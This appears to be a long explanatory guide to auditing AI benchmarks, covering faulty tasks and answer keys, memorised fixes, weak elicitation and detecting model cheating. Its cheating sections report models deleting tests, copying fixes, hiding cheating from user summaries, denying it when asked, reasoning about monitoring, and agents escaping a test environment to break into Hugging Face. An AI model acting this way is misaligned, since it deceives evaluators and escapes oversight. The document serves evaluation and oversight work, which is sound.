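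A twin test is worth running for an important claim. About 400 old items and 400 new ones give an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 80% to 71% in the earlier example. The evaluator should also give both sets to the previous model. Suppose that model scores 62% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, while the latest model scores 80% and 71%. The published gain is 18 points, but the gain on new items is 11. If the new items were merely harder, the previous model should have lost about as much as the latest one.

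This comparison is fair only if the previous model is close enough in ability to the one being tested. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a recent Qwen model when they used GPT-5, a better-matched control. When they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 on the Brier scale.

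## Auditing the tasks and the graders

A faulty test can produce a misleading score even if the model has never seen the test before. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI system that checks benchmarks task by task, found critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined across 168 benchmarks.

Faults in a benchmark matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the failures. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. Those tasks make up a fifth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but five sixths of the failures of a model that scores 88%. Anyone who studies the stronger model's failures to learn what it can't do will mostly find faulty tasks.

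### How SWE-bench marks a fix

Each task in SWE-bench is a bug report or feature request from one of 12 Python projects, which the project's developers had already resolved by changing the code. The model gets the text of the report and the project's code from before that change. Its fix has to pass a set of software tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The rest pass both before and after the developers' change, and check that the model's fix hasn't broken anything else.

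Developers wrote these tests to confirm one fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to its runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the 500 were still faulty.

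### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

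In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the original fix that weren't in the task description. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't include that name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails before the tests check any of its code.

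In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them hard. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Any faults in those are more likely to be lax tests, because o3 passed those problems reliably. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge all 500 tasks, and both rated the tests too strict in 23% of them. They also cite research in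 which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions.

### Strict tests and memorised fixes

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the best result at the time. But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the report doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

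OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised fixes. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the reference fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave exact line numbers after seeing only a task's identifier. OpenAI didn't publish a count of such cases, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the answers but not how much this raised their scores.

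Strict tests lower scores and leakage raises them, sometimes on the same task, as with `edit_only`. The 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise of 6 points. This doesn't prove that recall caused the rise, since earlier models may have passed some of the same problems. Better programming, better recall or both could explain it. Scores also had little room left below the ceiling, so the slow rise isn't evidence that progress was slowing.

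Aggarwal and Hu estimated how much strict tests had lowered scores. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add up to 12 points to a submission's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30. The estimate is an upper limit, because loosening any test lets some bad work through. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had criticised, 29% of failed fixes passed, and most of those they inspected missed a case that the deleted requirement had covered.

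### SWE-Bench Pro and the 70% ceiling

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Others adopted it too, including the Center for AI Safety, which explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* why it moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro.

A day after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent auditor who had checked 100 random Pro tasks urged people not to switch to Pro. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test passed only if the code evaluated the true statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false.

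In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had let through.

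Yet the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, no score could exceed 70%. Let *S* be a model's score, *b* the share of broken tasks and *q* the model's success rate on sound ones. The share of broken tasks that it passed is

$$f = \frac{S - (1-b)q}{b}$$

Even if the top model passed every sound task (*q* = 1), it must have passed about a third (10.3/30) of the broken ones. If it passed 95% of the sound tasks, the share rises to 46%.

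Lax tests explain some of these passes, because OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests accept incomplete work. But lax tests probably don't explain all of the passes. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points of the top score came from broken tasks, but lax tests were the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. By the agents' count, the figures are 7.7 points and 4.1%.

A correct solution can still pass a strict test if it follows the project's conventions and happens to use the expected name or message. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges had flagged, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

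Memorisation may also have contributed. OpenAI's probe in February found few traces of Pro's fixes in the models, and none reproduced a complete fix. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the Pro score OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.5 in April carried a note acknowledging evidence of memorisation. Some models cheated by copying the fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for that reason.

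Broken tasks still can't account for the whole rise. In the worst case, the earlier model passed none of them and the later model passed all of them. The later model would then have earned 50.3 of its 80.3 points on sound tasks, a success rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the earlier model. So the success rate on sound tasks at least doubled, although this calculation can't rule out memorised or copied fixes.

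Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how they corrected 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The corrected and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the corrections changed only grading files, for example to stop unrelated tests from running. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version.

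In one repaired task, a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. The original instructions said to use the folder name if an application's name was unreadable, so models reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No model had solved this task, but all five systems in the comparison did once engineers added the missing detail. A monitor who relied on the original score would have recorded a failure by the models.

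### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

A simpler weakness of question-and-answer tests is that the answer key can be wrong. The test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues kept a question only if leading models of the time failed it.

That rule makes the exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the others. The rule removes 76 sound questions and keeps 19, along with all 5 wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

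In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, had experts check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that 29% had answers that directly conflicted with published research. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key lists oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, don't count it as terrestrial matter, and expect it to be a solid rather than a gas. The exam's reviewers were not well placed to catch such errors, because they didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

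Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent counts as a dispute, so much of the gap between the two reviews may come from how they counted disputes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found similar problems in physics, where 16 of 99 questions had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

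Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the entire exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 questions as written, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score. Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the whole exam.

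The errors had also distorted comparisons between models. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 scored 14% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% before the repairs. Afterward, GPT-5.2 led with 52% to Gemini's 49%. On the full exam, Gemini's lead shrank from 7 points to 5. The score gains may be somewhat too large, because the reviewers used AI answers as evidence when they looked for errors and proposed repairs.

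Errors in an answer key usually hide real capability gains, but they can create apparent gains if the key leaks into training data, because a model can learn to give the wrong answers that earn credit. If a new model suddenly starts agreeing with answers that experts have rejected, leakage is a more likely explanation than improved scientific ability.

### How to audit a benchmark

Suppose a new model scores 72% on a 500-task benchmark and its predecessor scored 60%. A monitor with access to the tasks, the graders and both models' results can check whether faulty tasks or graders caused the gain.

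1. **Test the grader on work of known quality.** Besides accepting a known correct solution, the grader should reject an empty answer. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, goes further. Nearly half of that benchmark's 100 programming tasks come with extra solutions that the grader must classify correctly, including alternative, lazy and adversarial ones. A valid alternative that fails exposes a strict test, and a lazy solution that passes exposes a lax one.

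2. **Choose the items.** The tasks on which the two models got different results produce the entire gain, so the monitor should audit all of them if possible. A random sample of the rest is necessary to estimate the overall error rate. If 20 of 100 random tasks are faulty, the rate is 20%, plus or minus 8 points. If none are, the true rate could still be about 3%. Related items tell the monitor less than separate ones. In *VeRA* (2026), experts found no errors in 209 generated maths problems, which puts the error rate below 1.4%, but many were variants of one another. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

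When time is short, a good place to start an audit is with the questions that almost every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the multiple-choice statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam. This shortcut won't find tests that accept wrong answers, because models pass those.

3. **Screen with AI reviewers.** This is cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five AI models audited 50 complex tasks for less than $15. Using two models from different developers, and flagging a task only when both object, reduces false accusations. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, this caught 89% of tasks with known strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18%. If 100 of 500 tasks are faulty, error rates like these produce about 105 flags, of which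 85% are right. If only 25 are faulty, they produce about 41 flags, and barely half are right.

The AI reviewers should also examine failed attempts. Dan and colleagues had one AI system compare each task's instructions with its tests, and another examine strong models' failed attempts. The second system found 39 faulty-looking tasks that the first had missed.

4. **Have people decide.** Two specialists per flagged item, with a third if they disagree, is a sensible minimum. They should form a view before they read the AI's opinion, as OpenAI's engineers did for Pro, and they shouldn't know which model passed. The monitor must also fix the voting rule in advance. If each of five reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of sound tasks, independently of the others, a rule that one objection is enough would reject 23% of them, and a majority rule only 0.1%. For Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200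 flagged tasks, about two hours each, and decided that the complaints about 45 of them were unfounded.

5. **Restate both scores on the same sound items.** In this invented example, the audit finds 100 faulty tasks:

| Tasks | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 300 (60%) | 360 (72%) | 12 points |
| 100 faulty | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) | 40 points |
| 400 sound | 280 (70%) | 300 (75%) | 5 points |

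Both published scores were too low, but the published gain was more than twice the gain on sound tasks. The monitor should also find out why the new model passes so many faulty tasks, since leaked fixes or cheating could have raised its score on the sound tasks too.

Removing tasks because models failed them would raise any score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports that average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% after the tasks its system flagged were removed. This rise is informative only if the auditors judged each task without regard to whether models had failed it, and looked as hard for tests that were too lax as for tests that were too strict.

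Repairing faulty tasks preserves more of the benchmark than deleting them, but takes longer. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions and almost never changed the hidden tests, since a looser test might accept bad work. They accepted a correction only after an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution solved the task from the corrected instructions.

For items that reviewers can't settle, the monitor should report a range of scores, counting those items first as failures and then as passes. Epoch AI does something similar for the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it leaves out because they don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it changed GPT-5 Mini's by 0.1.

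Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results alongside the scores and add a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI released its conclusions about Pro but not its verdict on each task, so other developers couldn't use the audit to recalculate their own scores.

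## Checking whether the model cheated

Even a sound task gives a false score if the model passes it without doing the work. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out in *HACKTRACE* (2026) that when a program fails a test, a coding agent can get a pass either by repairing the program or by removing the test. Reinforcement learning can encourage such shortcuts. If an automatic grader accepts one during training, the model gets the same reward as for honest work and may later use similar shortcuts in a benchmark.

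METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task. Some models alter the tests or interfere with the scoring. Others write code that works only on the tested cases, find an answer meant to be hidden, or use a method the instructions forbid. A model that makes an honest attempt and passes a lax test hasn't cheated.

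### Whether abler models cheat more

A more capable model can spot flaws in a test that a weaker one would miss. It also gets longer tasks and more tools, which create more opportunities to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat. They changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent, shorter tasks from LiveCodeBench.

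More capable models generally cheated more in that study, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. More recent cheating rates vary widely between developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the safety company Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So greater ability gives a model more ways to cheat, but training has a large effect on whether it uses them. Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with METR's because its definition of cheating is broader and includes overstepping limits in ordinary office work.

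### Three time horizons from one set of runs

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
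| Success | More than 270 hours | None published |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would have been more than 20 times ahead of Opus 4.6.

One set of runs can produce such different figures because of the shape of METR's curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks without cheating. Its horizon is then about 11 hours. If counting cheated attempts as successes raises the 16-hour figure to 67%, the odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 2 to 1 at 16 hours, so they halve when tasks become 16 times as long. Another 16-fold increase halves them again, to 1 to 1, which puts the horizon at 256 hours. Adding 22 percentage points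 to the success rate on the long tasks has multiplied the horizon by about 23.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on which attempts its reviewers identified as cheating and how they scored them. The 270-hour figure was far outside the range the suite can measure. Dropping the cheated attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR also thinks the instructions in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

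METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### What each treatment assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and passes by cheating in 30. The evaluator wants to know how often it would have succeeded if it had never cheated. If it could have solved a share *r* of the cheated attempts honestly, the answer is

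$$\text{honest success rate} = 0.40 + 0.30\,r$$

Each treatment amounts to a guess about *r*.

Counting cheating as failure sets *r* to 0, for a score of 40%. This understates the ability of a model that took a shortcut on tasks it could have solved. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so models don't cheat only when they find the work too difficult. Shortcuts may also be easier to find in easy tasks.

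Counting cheating as success sets *r* to 1, which gives a score of 70% and credits the model with work it didn't do. A model that deletes a failing test in a 16-hour task may have finished in a minute, so passing doesn't show whether it can do 16 hours of engineering.

Dropping the cheated attempts gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. This assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as it did on the rest. On METR's suite, the assumption is that it would have done as well as it did on honest attempts at tasks of similar length. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the easier ones and the score is too high. There is some evidence that models cheat more when they are stuck. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failure, the average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

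Even the strictest treatment can overstate a model's ability, because cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success. If the model in the example cheated undetected in 10 of the 40 successes counted as honest, its corrected score would be 30%.

The best way to estimate *r* is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores, though it didn't prevent every kind of cheating.

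### How well reviewers detect cheating

METR searches its transcripts with language models, keywords and manual checks, then has several people review each suspicious run before anyone changes a score. Asking the model whether it cheated cannot replace these checks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

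AI reviewers have very different error rates on different material:

| Test of AI reviewers | Cheating caught | Honest runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| METR's MALT collection, 2025 | 80–90% | 5% |
| ImpossibleBench, short programming problems, 2025 | 86–89% | No exact figure |
| ImpossibleBench, larger software projects, 2025 | 42–65% | No exact figure |
| Kezendirane's order-processing task, 2026 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 44 |

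METR (2025) built MALT from transcripts of its own software and research tasks. It found the natural examples of cheating by searching for keywords and odd scores, with some automated screening, so MALT probably contains few of the subtle cases that such searches miss. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every pass on an impossible task as cheating, whether or not anyone noticed it. Their result for larger projects is therefore a better guide to complex work, although the reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, are now old models. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the code had to stay compatible with an earlier version.

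When cheating is rare, most accusations can be wrong, as with AI reviews of faulty tasks. If 30 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a reviewer that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs will flag about 26 cheating runs and about 49 honest ones. If 200 of the runs involve cheating and the reviewer catches half, the other 100 still count as successes and can add 10 points to the score.

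Honest failures are easy to confuse with cheating, because a model that makes a mistake may also report more progress than it achieved. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested reviewers on 60 runs of a small agent that had to match orders with delivery records. A small Llama model caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With different instructions, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 cheating attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better, catching 9 and flagging one honest failure, but 14 cheating attempts are too few for a precise estimate.

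A simple program with two rules caught all 14, because Kezendirane had written the rules for those known kinds of cheating. AI reviewers would be most useful for catching kinds that nobody anticipated, but Gemini did badly at this. In 25 new runs with a form of cheating that its instructions didn't name, it usually described the agent's action correctly but never flagged it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) similarly found that AI reviewers often dismissed deliberately empty or degenerate solutions as poor engineering.

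Reviewers should see both the model's reasoning and its actions. METR found that access to the reasoning made little difference to catching cheating in MALT, because the evidence was usually in the code. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK AISI in which Sol's reasoning described its strategies as cheating, while its summary for the user played them down or left them out. In OpenAI's own impossible coding tasks, however, Sol's reasoning often looked innocent, and only the final answer presented unverified work as complete.

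Reading transcripts one at a time can also miss cheating. Stein, Brown and colleagues, who developed a search tool called Meerkat, argue that some violations become visible only when an auditor compares several runs. For example, twenty runs that arrive at the same unusual answer may deserve a closer look even if each seems harmless on its own.

### Impossible tasks as a control

An evaluator can add some impossible tasks to a benchmark and treat passes on them as a warning about the rest of the scores. The evaluator first has to confirm that these tasks are impossible. Zhong and colleagues had to remove up to 8.8% of their altered SWE-bench tasks because the original fix, or no fix at all, still passed.

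The pass rate on these impossible tasks measures how readily a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly. It doesn't show what share of the model's passes on ordinary tasks came from cheating, because the model can often complete those honestly. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that on impossible coding tasks, Sol reasoned more often about how it would be graded or monitored than it did in simulations of normal use.

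The control has to use the same instructions as the main test, because a new prompt can change how much a model cheats without changing what it can do. On the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. Scores on the original tasks didn't differ significantly between the two sets of instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, but letting it hand a faulty task to a person cut the rate to 9%.

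This also explains how two evaluators can disagree about the same model. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with that scaffold, but the UK AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat less often than GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity runs (12% versus 15%).

### What skilled cheating shows

Finding an unknown weakness in a secured test environment can take a lot of skill, while deleting a test takes little. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in was strong evidence that the agents could attack real systems, but any answers they obtained that way would not show that they could solve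 the test's problems.

An evaluator should therefore mark such a run as cheating on the original task and record the exploit separately, as evidence about security skills. Otherwise a regulator who sees only the corrected score could miss a dangerous capability. The exploit shouldn't count towards the time horizon, because the human time for a task measures how long the intended work takes, not how long it takes to break into the grader.

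A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model doesn't necessarily mean that the model cheats less. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and warned that a sharp fall in detected cheating could mean future models had learned to hide it. A low rate is convincing only if the reviewers have shown they can catch subtle cases.

### Reporting the result

Evaluators should publish the detected cheating rate and the score under all three treatments. They should also state how they defined cheating, what share of known cases their reviewers catch, and how many tasks have no honest attempts left.

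How the evaluator scores cheating often won't change the conclusion. Suppose a model honestly solves 300 of 500 tasks and cheats on 10. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 62% if it counts as success and 61% if the evaluator drops those attempts. If its predecessor scored 50% without cheating, the new model is ahead in all three cases. But if it honestly solves 240 tasks and cheats on 60, the scores are 48%, 60% and 55% respectively, and the evaluator can't claim a gain without rerunning the cheated tasks.

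METR published all three horizons for Sol but gave no number for its cheating rate, saying only that it was higher than that of other public models. Readers therefore can't tell how much more or less a later model cheats than Sol.

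## How weak elicitation hides a capability

Weak elicitation makes a model's score too low because the evaluator has given the model less help than a realistic user could.

### Unclear instructions and no room to reason

A prompt may not make the task clear to a model. This is a particular problem for models trained only to continue text, which may respond to a test question by writing another question. A few solved examples in the prompt show the model both the task and the expected format.

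*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that including examples in the prompt helps much more on some tests than on others. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. On two other tests, examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size.

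A model can also understand a question but have no room to write out its working. Suppose a train has 8 coaches with 64 seats each, three quarters of the seats are taken, and then 90 passengers get off. A model that is allowed to write only the final number of passengers has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. If it can write down 512 seats, then 384 passengers, then 294, each step is easy and it can read its earlier results.

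In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer. On two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, this raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any solved examples.

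Prompting existing models to reason before they answered improved their results without further training, so earlier tests had underestimated what those models could do. An evaluator who tried the method only on a small model might have concluded that it didn't work, because the gains were usually larger in larger models. Developers now train most frontier models to reason before they answer, so the prompt matters much less, but an evaluator can still underestimate a model by turning its reasoning off or setting its reasoning effort too low.

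### Missing tools and poor scaffolds

Without tools, a model has to do arithmetic itself and recall facts from memory. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. Tools don't always help, though. Toolformer also had access to a translation system, but its translation scores didn't improve significantly.

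A model with the right tools can still do badly in a poor scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold. The model had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%.

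The best scaffolds typically let a model do more computation, and many have prompts written for SWE-bench, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again. So we can't credit the 29-point difference to the scaffold's design alone. The difference still shows that the model could fix many more bugs than the first score suggested, because a programmer with similar bugs could use similar software. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of programming, where those prompts might not help.

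Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 54% by January 2026 with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. Some models had scored over 80% by then, so extrapolating only from the simple scaffold would have greatly underestimated them. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. They think this is probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting Cybench performance. A small difference between a simple scaffold and the best available one may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard to improve the score.

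METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had tested. But a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had too little time to fix them and concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities. The test established a minimum for what the models could do, and the rapid improvement suggested that further work would raise it.

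### Too little computation and too few attempts

An agent can run out of time or tokens before it finishes a task, or choose to stop early. One benchmark gives AI agents up to 10 hours to train a language model to do well on a particular test. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after an average of two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. But an agent may work longer when its approach is already going well, so the extra time may not explain the higher scores.

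Weak elicitation can also make comparisons with people unfair. In the original study of PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. But the experts had four times as long, and their result was the best of three attempts.

More computation doesn't always help. METR gave two versions of DeepSeek-R1 a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and the other DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million. Based on a preliminary analysis, METR expected that only Qwen2.5-72B might have gained much from a larger budget. That conclusion applies only to the scaffold METR used. METR spent about one working day eliciting each model's abilities, and acknowledged that another scaffold might have been much more effective.

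A single attempt can miss an ability that a model only sometimes shows. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy of it, trained to judge solutions, chose one. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer the problems directly.

### No fine-tuning, and refusals

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't. METR (2024) compared agents built on different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mix of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 after pretraining raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and use of computation had a smaller effect.

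The tasks may have been at just the right difficulty for the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate these gains. But METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says that evaluators could probably improve agents significantly more, especially with access to the model's parameters or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the ability was already there. The amount of training is one clue. OpenAI used about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to use a web browser. This took roughly 0.01% of the computation used in pretraining, probably too little for the model to have learned much about the subjects of its test questions. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, which took about 10% as much computation as pretraining, so much of Minerva's improvement in maths could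 be new learning. Few users could afford to repeat that training.

Safety training can hide an ability by making the model refuse a task. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored lower on parts of a test because it often refused to reimplement the OpenAI API, the interface that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. A user who finds a wording the model accepts might still get it to do the task.

OpenAI's test also had errors that inflated scores. The automatic grader sometimes passed attempts that left out major parts of a task, for example by running an easier model than the one specified. OpenAI found these errors by inspecting the passes by hand. An evaluator who corrected only for the refusals would have overestimated the models.

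### Expressing the gain as training computation

A 10-point gain on a maths test and a 10-point gain on a knowledge test aren't necessarily the same size. Davidson and colleagues made such gains easier to compare by asking how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with computation *C*, without the new technique.
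2. Measure its score *p*\* with the technique.
3. Estimate the training computation *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

For chain-of-thought prompting, they used the two PaLM models. Both had learned from 780 billion tokens, so their training computation was proportional to their size. The 62-billion-parameter model gained more from the prompts than it would have gained from growing to 540 billion parameters, so

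$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} \approx \frac{540}{62} \approx 9$$

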